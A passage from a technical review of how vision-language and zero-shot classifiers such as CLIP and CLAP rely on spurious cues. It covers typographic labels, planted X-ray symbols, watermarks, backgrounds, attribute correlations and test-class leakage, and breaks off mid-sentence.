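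In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, the same group (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) went on to look for the source of the effect inside the encoder. Among the attention heads, which gather information from different parts of a picture, they identified some that respond mainly to text. Stopping these heads from passing information from the picture into its final embedding raised average accuracy on the edited photographs from 57.7% to 76.7%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs only from 81.5% to 81.1%. The encoders had thus picked up enough information to recognise many of the misclassified objects, but the word outweighed it in the final embedding.

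A misleading word can also lower accuracy by covering the object. Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, put a sticker with the wrong class name in the middle of ImageNet pictures. SigLIP 2, a newer SigLIP model, classified 48.3% of them correctly. In a similar test, it gave the written class only 10.5% of the time. If the two tests are comparable, most of the errors in the first were not the written class. Mao and colleagues also trained a version of the encoder that takes instructions, and it classified 51.5% correctly when instructed to ignore the text.

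### Marks on chest X-rays

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, planted a cue in the training data too. They chose a symbol for each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and stamped them on chest X-rays. About 81% of the training images got the symbols for the findings the patient had, 9% got the symbols for the findings the patient did not have, and 10% got none. The symbols resemble the hospital markers on real X-rays, but their link to the diagnosis is probably stronger than usual.

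The researchers trained one network on diagnostic labels and another, with the same type of image encoder, to match X-rays with radiologists' reports, as CLIP matches pictures with captions. The symbols appeared on the images but not in the reports. For zero-shot classification, the researchers used the average embedding of 50 reports on patients with a given finding instead of a prompt.

Palepu and Beam tested the models on 234 X-rays from another collection. They measured the AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with the finding gets a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model that always scores the X-ray without the finding higher gets 0. The table shows the AUC for models trained on marked images, averaged over the five findings.

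| Model | No symbols in the test | Symbol on X-rays with the finding | Symbol on X-rays without the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Image-text, zero-shot | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Supervised, after further training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Image-text, after further training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The further training used a small set of labelled X-rays without symbols. Afterwards, the image-text model scored 0.648 when the symbols were misleading, and the supervised model scored 0.012. Part of this gap may exist because the image-text model got a new output layer, trained only on unmarked images, while the supervised model kept the one trained on marked images.

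The zero-shot result doesn't have this problem, and it shows a much smaller advantage. When the symbols were misleading, the zero-shot classifier ranked a patient with the finding above a patient without it only about one time in six. The same method scored 0.737 on those images when its training data had no symbols. Training on reports weakened the shortcut, but the classifier still relied more on the symbol than on signs of the disease.

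### Identifiers in images and captions

A cue can also appear in both the image and its caption. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) gave each image its own number, overlaying the digits on the image and adding them to the end of its captions. They left the rest of the image and captions unchanged, so a model could still learn everything it would have learned without the number, and they tested whether it did.

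They trained two models on two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. One was a pretrained CLIP model, and the other was VSE++, a smaller model trained from scratch. They measured how often the correct caption for an image came in the top 1, 5 and 10 results, and how often the correct image for a caption did. The six percentages add up to a maximum of 600.

With the numbers present in the test, both models scored a perfect 600. The table shows the scores on test data without numbers. The last two columns show results for two attempts to reduce reliance on the shortcut. One also makes the model reconstruct the caption's meaning from its embedding. The other disturbs the features that the model currently uses during training to tell true pairs from false ones.

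| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and reconstruction | With numbers and disturbed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

VSE++ learned almost nothing except the numbers. CLIP performed worse after this training than before it, so it lost some of what it had already learned. Neither remedy restored the original performance, and disturbing the features did not help VSE++.

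The numbers might have lowered performance just by covering part of the picture or cluttering the caption. To check, Bleeker and colleagues put them only on the images or only in the captions. CLIP's performance didn't drop in either case, and VSE++ did slightly worse only when the numbers were in the captions.

### Why one modality or both makes a difference

The X-ray experiment suggests that image-text training offers some protection against shortcuts, but in the caption experiment this training taught models a shortcut and little else. Both results can be true because the cues differ in how much they help match an image with its text.

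The contrastive loss rewards a model for picking the correct text out of a batch. Palepu and Beam used batches of 32. If a model uses no information from an image, all 32 reports are equally likely and the loss is ln 32, or about 3.47. Suppose a symbol reliably indicates one finding, and half the patients in the batch have that finding. The symbol then narrows the choice to 16 reports, and the loss falls to ln 16, or about 2.77. To lower it further, the model has to learn something else about the X-ray.

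A unique number on both the image and the caption narrows the choice to one caption. The loss then falls to ln 1, which is zero, so learning anything else can't reduce it further. A unique number on the image alone leaves all the captions equally likely, so it is useless for matching. The X-ray symbol is partly useful for matching because, although it appears only on the image, it accompanies a disease that the report describes.

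Bleeker and colleagues also varied how many pairs shared each number, since a shared number identifies a pair less precisely. The more distinct numbers they used, the worse the models did once the numbers were removed, as this account predicts.

It also explains why the supervised X-ray network relied on the symbols more. A symbol is almost enough to predict a yes-or-no label, but it predicts only a small part of a report. Palepu and Beam give a similar explanation, and it agrees with Xue and colleagues' theorem, in which CLIP's advantage depends on captions that describe differences within a class.

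Written words may be a natural example of a cue that appears in both images and text. A photograph of a book or a shop sign often has a caption that repeats the visible text. That would help explain why a single word on a sticky note can outweigh the object next to it.

### Two cues at once

Real pictures contain many cues, so a model that stops using one can switch to another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to test this. Each picture shows a car against a background, with another object to the right of the car. The model must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the other object, which might be a fire hydrant or a cow. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, and neither matches in 0.25%.

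They trained supervised networks rather than zero-shot classifiers. An ordinary network reached 97.6% accuracy on data with the same mix as the training set. They compared it with group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and it needs labels for the cue to form those groups. The table shows how many points of accuracy each network lost when the cues did not match the car.

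| Training | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO with both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Using background labels reduced reliance on the background but more than doubled the loss from misleading objects, and object labels had the reverse effect. This makes sense because when the groups are based only on the background, the object still matches the car in 95% of the pictures in every group. Labels for only one cue still helped when both cues were misleading, so the added reliance on the other cue didn't cancel the whole benefit.

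Some methods avoid the need for labels by inferring the cue from an early version of the network, so their results depend on how long that network has trained. After one pass through the training data, the ordinary network's answers agreed with the background on 82.6% of validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. One such method, JTT, reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object when it used the network after one pass. Using the network after two passes had the opposite effect.

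Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate final layer for each cue, on pictures with that cue altered, and then combines the layers. It reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but it requires knowing the cues in advance.

### A watermark on ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a cue that nobody had planted. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. To test its effect, they made ImageNet-W by putting a similar watermark on every validation picture. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4% overall but rose by 40 points on cartons.

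Zero-shot CLIP models lost only 3.6 to 4.9 points of overall accuracy. Their accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points, and Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, the web data used to train some of these models. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so a 12-point rise amounts to six pictures. Across all classes, the probability these models assigned to "carton" rose by at most 0.03 points. Most of the overall loss must therefore have another cause, perhaps that the watermark obscures the picture.

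The evidence that fixing one cue amplifies another is also weaker here than on UrbanCars. Training ResNet-50's final layer on watermarked pictures reduced the accuracy drop caused by the watermark from 25.4 to 5.8 points, while the drop on a test of background reliance grew only from 5.19 to 5.34. Training on pictures with altered textures increased the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures.

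### From planted cues to everyday errors

Planting a cue can show that a model takes a shortcut, but not how often it does so on ordinary pictures, which also depends on how often the cue is misleading there. In SCAM, every photograph contains a misleading word. If only one photograph in a thousand did, and the model got half of those wrong because of the word, its accuracy would fall by 0.05 percentage points. The error rate in the planted test matters more if someone is deliberately trying to mislead the model.

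ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76% of all pictures in ImageNet's ordinary validation set but only 48% of the carton pictures, none of which has the carton watermark. Even if the missing watermark explained that entire gap, it would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points, because cartons are one class in a thousand. The same network's accuracy falls by 26.7 points on ImageNet-W, where every picture has the watermark.

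## Tests on held-out classes: correlated attributes and errors on new classes

Tests on held-out classes break the link between cue and class by changing the classes, rather than by editing pictures as the experiments with planted cues did. Researchers train a system on a set of seen classes, then test it on new classes whose images were all withheld from training. Properties that always occurred together among the seen classes may occur separately among the new ones, and a system that has confused them will then make errors.

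### The plain and the generalized test

In the plain version of the test, every image comes from an unseen class and the system chooses only among unseen classes. In generalized zero-shot learning, the test also includes new images of the seen classes, and the system chooses among all classes. Xian and colleagues recommend the generalized version as more practical.

Most of this research uses the same four datasets, with the splits that Xian and colleagues proposed.

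| Dataset | Content | Images | Attributes | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2 | Animals | 37,322 | 85 | 40 | 10 |
| aPY | Objects and animals | 15,339 | 64 | 20 | 12 |
| CUB | Bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 150 | 50 |
| SUN | Scenes | 14,340 | 102 | 645 | 72 |

AWA2 is a successor to Animals with Attributes, with new photographs of the same 50 animals. Xian and colleagues calculate accuracy for each class separately and then average over classes, so a class with few images counts as much as one with many. In the generalized test this gives two figures, S for seen classes and U for unseen ones, which they combine in the harmonic mean:

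H = 2SU / (S + U)

The harmonic mean, H, is high only when a system does well on both seen and unseen classes. A system with 90% accuracy on seen classes and 10% on unseen ones has an ordinary average of 50% but an H of only 18%.

### How an attribute detector learns the wrong property

Jayaraman and Grauman (2014), in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, ask how anyone could learn "furry" and "brown" separately from pictures of furry brown bears. The table below extends their example to three attributes for four seen and three unseen animals, where 1 means the animal has the attribute. The last column gives the outputs of three attribute detectors that respond only to fur. The "brown" and "furry" detectors output 1 if there is fur, and the "smooth skin" detector outputs 1 if there is none.

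| Animal | In training? | Brown | Furry | Smooth skin | Outputs of fur-driven detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown bear | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Beaver | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Dolphin | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Killer whale | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Toad | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Green frog | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Polar bear | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

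All the outputs for the seen animals are correct, so the mistake can't be detected from the training data. But the outputs for the toad match the green frog's list exactly, so the system classifies the toad as a frog. The outputs for the polar bear differ in one place from both its own list and the toad's, so the two classes tie.

In *Improving Generalization via Attribute Selection on Out-of-the-box Data*, Xu, Tsang and Liu (2019) work out the minimum number of wrong outputs needed to misclassify an image. They treat attribute lists as error-correcting codes, which still work when a few digits are wrong. Let τ be the smallest number of attributes in which any two candidate classes differ. If the system picks the wrong class, its outputs are at least as far from the right class's attribute list as from the wrong class's list. The two distances add up to at least τ, so at least τ/2 outputs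 must be wrong. Each pair of new animals in the table differs in two attributes, so one error can be enough.

Longer lists usually increase τ, which helps if errors are scattered. But a shortcut can cause several errors at once, as with the toad's two wrong outputs. Training on a brown animal without fur would expose the problem. The earlier result on the span of the seen classes covers the extreme case, where the seen classes contain no information about a difference between two new ones.

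### Allowing for unreliable detectors

Jayaraman and Grauman's remedy accounts for how often each detector is wrong. They use a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify an image by checking one attribute at a time. Since the new classes have no training images, they train the trees on the classes' attribute lists.

The researchers measure each detector's error rates on held-out images of seen classes and use them to divide each list between the branches, rather than assuming perfect detectors. If the "gray" detector recognizes only 60% of gray things, 60% of the "elephant" list goes down the "gray" branch and 40% goes down the other. At each step, the algorithm picks the question that best separates the classes after this division. It never picks a detector that fires equally often with and without the attribute, because that detector can't help separate the classes.

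The table compares the forest's accuracy with that of direct attribute prediction, the original method that multiplies attribute probabilities. The results are from the plain test on the original Animals with Attributes (AwA), aPY and ten randomly chosen SUN classes.

| Method | AwA | aPY | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 40.5% | 18.1% | 52.5% |
| Forest that assumes perfect detectors | 36.7% | 12.7% | 13.2% |
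| Forest with error rates from seen classes | 43.0% | 26.0% | 56.2% |
| Forest with error rates from the unseen classes | 54.2% | 33.5% | 66.7% |

The last row is only an upper bound, since it requires labelled images of the new classes. Accuracy on AwA rises by 11 points when the forest has the detectors' true error rates on the new animals, so the rates measured on seen animals were poor estimates of those on new ones.

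Attribute shortcuts would have this effect. The "brown" detector in the example, which relies on fur, makes no errors on the seen animals, so the forest would treat its output as fully reliable. But the effect could have other causes, since an attribute can also look different in a new class. Jayaraman and Grauman give the example of bumpiness, which looks different on a road than in a rash. They tried measuring error rates on the seen classes most similar to the new ones, but this made almost no difference. They left correlations between attributes to future work.

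### Correlation shift

*Addressing Target Shift in Zero-shot Learning using Grouped Adversarial Learning* (Chemmengath, Paul and colleagues, 2020) deals with these correlations directly. It calls a change in how attributes correlate between seen and unseen classes "correlation shift". The method needs the new classes' attribute lists during training, but none of their images, so the resulting classifier is tailored to those classes.

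For two attributes with correlation ρₛ among the seen classes and ρᵤ among the unseen ones, they define the shift as

Δ = max{ sign(ρₛ) × (ρₛ − ρᵤ), 0 }

In the table of animals, "brown" and "furry" have a correlation of 1 among the seen classes and −0.5 among the unseen ones, so Δ is 1.5. For "brown" and "smooth skin", the correlation goes from −1 to −0.5, so Δ is 0.5. If a correlation keeps its sign and is stronger among the unseen classes, Δ is zero, because relying on it then helps.

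To stop a "brown" detector from using fur, they add a second predictor that tries to read "furry" from the same internal features h(x). Training looks for features that make the first predictor accurate and the second one inaccurate, by minimizing

loss("brown" from h(x)) − λ × loss("furry" from h(x))

over the features and the first predictor, while the second predictor is free to improve as much as it can. The weight λ sets the strength of the correction.

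The first test used artificial data with two labels that agreed 80% of the time in training, a correlation of 0.6. An ordinary classifier's accuracy on the first label fell steadily as the correlation in the test data fell. With λ = 1, accuracy was much more stable, and this setting did best when the labels were uncorrelated. A larger λ did better when the test correlation was around −0.5, because the model had given negative weights to the second label's features. It treated the labels as if they tended to disagree, even though they usually agreed in training. Too strong a correction can therefore create a dependence in the opposite direction.

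With 85 or more attributes, a separate opponent for every pair would be impractical. Chemmengath and colleagues therefore group attributes whose correlations stay fairly stable and let each group share features. They apply the correction only between groups, with more weight where Δ is larger. On AWA2, one group contains "swims", "fish", "arctic", "coastal", "ocean" and "water". This dataset thus describes animals partly by their habitat, so a background can influence the prediction through a legitimate attribute.

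Chemmengath and colleagues added the correction to four methods that score an image against a class with a learned matrix and differ mainly in their training loss. The table shows each method's accuracy in the plain test with and without the correction. The last column is for a new split of AWA2, which they chose to make the correlation shift as large as they could.

| Method | aPY | AWA2 | CUB | SUN | AWA2, high-shift split |
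|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 32.8 → 38.3 | 52.9 → 58.2 | 50.0 → 52.3 | 61.9 → 62.2 | 25.3 → 42.5 |
| DeViSE | 33.3 → 38.9 | 57.7 → 59.4 | 44.1 → 51.7 | 55.7 → 57.4 | 33.1 → 38.2 |
| SJE | 32.9 → 40.5 | 58.3 → 62.2 | 49.4 → 53.2 | 53.5 → 60.3 | 27.9 → 40.2 |
| Softmax | 33.8 → 40.0 | 55.4 → 62.1 | 50.1 → 52.2 | 61.7 → 60.8 | 32.1 → 41.5 |
| Average Δ | 0.073 | 0.161 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.255 |

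Accuracy rose in every case except softmax on SUN. But the gains on the standard splits are less impressive because the baselines were low. Chemmengath and colleagues used a public reimplementation of ALE, DeViSE and SJE that often did worse than the versions Xian and colleagues had tested. Their uncorrected ALE scored 52.9% on AWA2, whereas Xian and colleagues reported 62.5%. In seven of the twelve comparisons for these three methods, the corrected version still scored below Xian and colleagues' uncorrected result.

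The gains also don't closely follow the size of the shift. DeViSE gained 7.6 points on CUB, where correlations hardly change, so the correction probably helps in some other way too. The high-shift split of AWA2 is better evidence that the correction helps with changed correlations. The uncorrected methods scored 23 to 30 points lower there than on the standard split, and the average gain from the correction rose from 4.4 to 11 points. Some of that drop may come from harder test classes, since the two splits hold out different animals. On a similar split of aPY, the shift nearly doubled, but the average gain fell slightly, from 6.2 to 5.2 points.

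### Measuring spurious links with a discriminator

Another family of methods generates training data for the new classes. On the seen classes, a generator learns to produce image features from an attribute list and random noise. It then produces features for each new class from that class's list, and an ordinary classifier trains on them. A second network, the discriminator, guides the generator's training with a score D(v, a), which is high if the features v look like those of a real image of a class with attribute list a.

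Ye, Gowda and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroDiff++*, use this score to measure how spurious the learned links between images and class descriptions are. They take the difference

score gap = D(training image, its class's list) − D(test image, its class's list)

and calculate it once for test images of seen classes and once for unseen classes. All these images are real and have the correct list, so a large gap means that the discriminator treats real images as fakes because it didn't train on them. In f-VAEGAN, an established method of this kind, both gaps grew throughout training, and they were larger when the training set was smaller. With few images per class, the discriminator can memorize them instead of learning what the attributes look like.

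"Spurious" has a wider meaning here than in the experiments with planted cues. A discriminator that memorized its training images would show a gap even if those images contained no misleading cue, and when there is a cue, the gap doesn't show what it is. More training data doesn't always raise accuracy. In the plain test on AWA2, f-VAEGAN scored 73.1% with 10% of the training data, 81.2% with 30% and 75.8% with all of it.

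ZeroDiff++ changes the training in three ways. It adds varying amounts of noise to the image features, so that each image yields many training examples and is harder to memorize. It supplements each class's attribute list with a description of the individual image, because the list can be wrong for a particular animal. AWA2, for instance, labels every fox "red", including white foxes. It also uses three discriminators, which check the generated features against the class list, the noise process and the individual description.

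Two further steps use the unlabeled test images. A preliminary classifier predicts which unseen class each image belongs to, and the generator adapts by learning to reconstruct the image's features. The generator then produces training features for the unseen classes from partly noised test features instead of pure noise.

The table compares f-VAEGAN with ZeroDiff, the group's earlier version, which has only the changes to training, and with ZeroDiff++.

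| Method | Plain test: AWA2 | CUB | SUN | Harmonic mean: AWA2 | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-VAEGAN | 75.8 | 85.1 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 80.3 | 58.4 |
| ZeroDiff | 87.3 | 87.5 | 77.3 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 59.8 |
| ZeroDiff++ | 93.5 | 87.7 | 80.2 | 92.3 | 85.4 | 69.6 |

ZeroDiff++'s harmonic mean of 92.3 on AWA2 combines 90.7% accuracy on unseen classes with 93.9% on seen ones. With a tenth of the training data, it still reached 92.0, compared with 54.4 for f-VAEGAN. ZeroDiff++ was less robust on SUN, where its harmonic mean dropped to 41.0.

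These figures are not directly comparable with those of most other methods. The two extra steps in ZeroDiff++ use unlabelled images of the unseen classes during training, which makes the method transductive by Xian and colleagues' definition. As Ye and colleagues describe the steps, these images are also already sorted into seen and unseen, and that sorting is part of what the generalized test is meant to measure. ZeroDiff is therefore the fairer comparison. In the plain test, it beats f-VAEGAN by 11.5 points on AWA2 but by only about two points on CUB and SUN.

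### Bias towards seen classes

A system can learn the attributes correctly and still fail on new classes in the generalized test, because training on seen classes raises their scores. DiffusionZSL, another method in Ye and colleagues' comparison, classified 76.4% of the AWA2 test images correctly when choosing only among the unseen classes, but only 6.4% when the seen classes were also candidates. Confusing brown with furry would have lowered its accuracy in the plain test too.

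CLIP's results support this explanation. It had no labelled images of either the seen or the unseen classes, and its accuracy was similar on both. On AWA2 it scored 77.6% on unseen classes and 81.6% on seen classes, and on CUB it scored 29.6% and 29.8%.

The usual remedy is calibration, which subtracts a constant γ from the score of every seen class before picking the highest score (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*). If γ is very large, the system picks only unseen classes, and if it is very negative, only seen ones. Researchers can also plot seen against unseen accuracy for every value of γ and report the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on a single choice of γ.

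Results at a single value of γ can be misleading. Peng and colleagues made tiny changes to the pixels of AWA2 images to fool ReZSL, an attribute-based method. At the original γ, its harmonic mean fell from 71.0 to 0.0 because it misclassified every image of a seen class. With a smaller γ, the harmonic mean was 33.6, so the fall to zero was partly due to calibration, though the attack still did real damage.

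Comparing the plain and generalized tests gives a rough idea of how much this bias matters. On unaltered AWA2 images, the three methods that Peng and colleagues tested misclassified 22% to 32% of new-class images in the plain test, where seen classes aren't candidates. Adding the seen classes as candidates, with calibration, raised the error rate by 6 to 8 percentage points. Most of the errors on new classes therefore had some other cause, such as attribute shortcuts, weak detectors or animals that look alike.

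The two causes can also produce the same wrong answer. The outputs for the toad in the earlier example match the dolphin's list as well as they match the frog's, so in a generalized test the system might call it a dolphin. That would look like bias towards seen classes, but subtracting γ from the dolphin's score would only change the answer to "green frog".

### Test classes in the pretraining data

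Unlike the other two problems, which lower accuracy, leakage raises it on supposedly new classes and can hide a shortcut. If the image network has already trained on labelled toads, it may recognize a toad even without a reliable "brown" detector.

Xian and colleagues proposed new splits because some test classes in the old ones overlapped with ImageNet. In Animals with Attributes, 6 of the 10 test classes overlapped, including the leopard and the giant panda, and ALE's accuracy fell from 78.6% on the old split to 59.9% on the new one. On CUB, where only 1 of 50 test classes overlapped, accuracy rose slightly, from 53.2% to 54.9%. But it also rose on aPY, from 30.9% to 39.7%, even though 7 of the 12 test classes overlapped. The old and new splits test different classes, so a change in accuracy reflects differences in their difficulty as well as the overlap.

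Tavares, Ayres and colleagues (2024), in *On Class Separability Pitfalls in Audio-Text Contrastive Zero-Shot Learning*, avoided this problem by keeping the test fixed and changing the training data. They studied CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP that matches sounds with text. Their test set was ESC-50, which has 2,000 recordings in 50 classes such as "rooster" and "pouring water". CLAP starts from an audio network pretrained on labelled sounds and then trains on captioned sounds. They removed the test classes from the data for either stage or both, and also tried skipping the audio pretraining.

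| Captioned training data | Audio pretraining with test classes | Audio pretraining without test classes | No audio pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| With test classes | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Without test classes | 48% | 40% | 14% |

Removing the test classes from both stages cut CLAP's accuracy from 73% to 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. CLAP could therefore still recognize many sounds it had no examples of, but far fewer than the standard result suggests. The leak may not explain the whole drop, because filtering the captioned data also left CLAP with less to learn from. The filter removed every recording whose caption contained a word from the class names, which include common words such as "water" and "door".

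To find out where the accuracy came from, Tavares and colleagues measured how well the classes formed separate clusters in the audio embeddings of each of the six versions. This separation had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy. The clusters had mostly formed before the training with captions. Classes that the pretrained audio network mixed up, such as cows and sheep in the version without test classes, stayed mixed up afterwards. The text embeddings were arranged differently, with "clock alarm" next to "clock tick" even though the two sound nothing alike. A high zero-shot score can thus depend largely on distinctions that the audio network learned from labels, with the text adding little more than names for the clusters.

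The same overlap affects later work on audio. *SonicCaps* (2026) notes that ESC-50 comes from a website that also supplied training data for the paper's own model and all the models it compares, and adds a test on recordings from an unrelated source. *VocSim* (2025) found confirmed or likely overlap in several of its public test sets and considers only its unpublished speech recordings free of leakage.

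## Benchmarks on photographs: how many errors come from the background

Researchers have tried to measure how many errors backgrounds cause by comparing photographs of the same kind of animal in different surroundings. CLIP does much worse in some surroundings than in others, but they disagree about how much of the drop comes from the background itself.

### Polar bears on grass

Wang and colleagues built the CounterAnimal benchmark to look for real photographs on which CLIP fails because of a strong background cue, as their theorem predicts. They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photos per animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. They removed poor photos by hand and labelled the rest by background, such as snow, grass or water.

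They then ran one CLIP model on the photos, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photos with the highest-accuracy background became the animal's "easy" group, and photos with the lowest-accuracy background became its "hard" group. The benchmark has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones.

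The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees. Accuracy fell most for water snakes, from 68.9% in water to 1.2% on the ground. As with "waterbird", the word "water" in the class name may contribute to this drop.

The table shows average accuracy for some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested. In a name such as ViT-B/32, the letter after "ViT" gives the size of the network (B, L, H, G and bigG, from smallest to largest), and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides a picture into. DataComp and DFN are web collections filtered more strictly than LAION. The supervised networks were trained on ImageNet's labels. The last column comes from a second version of the benchmark, described below.

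| Model | Training data | Easy photos | Hard photos | Drop | Drop in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photos) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 14.6 |
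| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 12.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP models, contrary to earlier results on altered versions of ImageNet. However, the ImageNet models had the advantage of training on labelled pictures of all 45 animals. Many of them were also more accurate on the easy photos, and more accurate models generally have smaller drops in accuracy.

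The difference is smaller and less consistent between models with similar accuracy on the easy photos. The supervised ViT-B/16 and the CLIP model trained on DFN-2B both scored 85.0% on the easy photos, but the supervised network scored 4.4 points higher on the hard ones. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and VGG-11, an older supervised network, both scored about 73% on the easy photos, and they scored 56.6% and 56.1% on the hard ones, respectively.

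### What the selection does to the result

CounterAnimal contains only animals and backgrounds on which one CLIP model did badly. This exaggerates that model's drop in accuracy, because chance affects which backgrounds come out best and worst. Suppose an animal has five backgrounds with 145 photos each, about the average group size in CounterAnimal, and the model's true accuracy is 70% on all of them. Sampling error alone would produce a gap of about nine points between the best and worst backgrounds, enough to pass the five-point threshold. Testing other models on the same photos removes only part of this error, since blurred or cluttered photos are hard for every model.

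Wang and colleagues chose the photos this way to expose the cues that CLIP in particular had learned. When they tested other ViT-B/32 models, accuracy dropped by 22 to 24 points, compared with 30 for the model used to choose the photos, so most of the effect carries over to other training data. The effect reversed for a few animals. For example, one CLIP model's accuracy on beavers was nine points higher in the hard group than in the easy one.

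They also replaced their single prompt with the average of OpenAI's 80 prompts, which reduced the drop for the model used in the selection from 30.2 to 23.5 points. They concede that the selection had overfitted, mainly to the prompt.

Wang and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark by repeating the selection with a supervised ResNet-50 in place of CLIP. This time, the supervised networks generally had the larger drops. They take this as evidence that the two kinds of model learn different cues, which would justify a separate benchmark for CLIP. But it also means neither version can show which kind of model relies less on backgrounds overall. Averaged over the two versions, the supervised ViT-B/16 lost 14.2 points, and CLIP models of the same size lost between 14.5 and 20.7.

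Another check supports the idea that the hard backgrounds are rare in CLIP's training data. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B for the 100 pictures that best matched each animal's name and counted the backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they counted. Polar bears appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. Arctic foxes were an exception, with 23 pictures on snow and 26 on grass. The selecting model's accuracy on them still fell from 67.5% on snow to 26.1% on grass.

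### When the animal changes too

Comparing photos of a species on different backgrounds doesn't separate the effect of the background from that of the animal's appearance, because both can change. The Arctic fox has a white coat in winter and a brown one in summer, so it is often a different colour in photos on grass than in photos on snow. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree usually has them folded.

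An object's appearance alone can cause large drops in accuracy. *Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP recognized 97.3% of typical pears, but only 45.2% of peeled pears and 30.3% of puréed ones. It recognized 84.5% of typical foxes but 52.0% of Arctic foxes, which can look more like wolves. In a test that asked for "ape" or "monkey" among other animals, accuracy was 93.5% for other apes but 14% for gibbons, which are apes but are smaller than most and resemble monkeys.

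These errors can be explained without a misleading background. A puréed pear lacks the shape and skin by which people usually recognize a pear, and a single text vector for "pear" probably lies closest to the image embeddings of whole pears. Moayeri and colleagues found that accuracy was lower for ImageNet classes whose image embeddings varied more.

CLIP can often recognize unusual examples if the text describes them. Adding "molten" to "cake" raised average precision by more than 40 points. Average precision measures how well the scores rank pictures of molten cake above pictures of other things. Moayeri and colleagues therefore had a language model list different kinds, conditions and settings for every class, and embedded a text for each. The score for a class was the average of the image's 16 highest similarities to that class's texts. A picture of an Arctic fox then needs to match only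 some of the descriptions of foxes, rather than resemble the average fox.

The gains were small. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.9%, and from 34.4% to 37.3% on the worst fifth of classes. On DollarStreet, a set of photos of household objects from around the world, accuracy for the income group with the worst results rose from 34.8% to 37.2%. Averaging fewer than 16 similarities further raised accuracy on the worst classes but eventually lowered overall accuracy, because a single unreliable description could then determine the prediction.

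### Which part of the picture drives an error

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue that CounterAnimal attributes too many errors to the background. They developed a method called CCI that estimates how much each region of a picture contributes to CLIP's answer. It works as follows:

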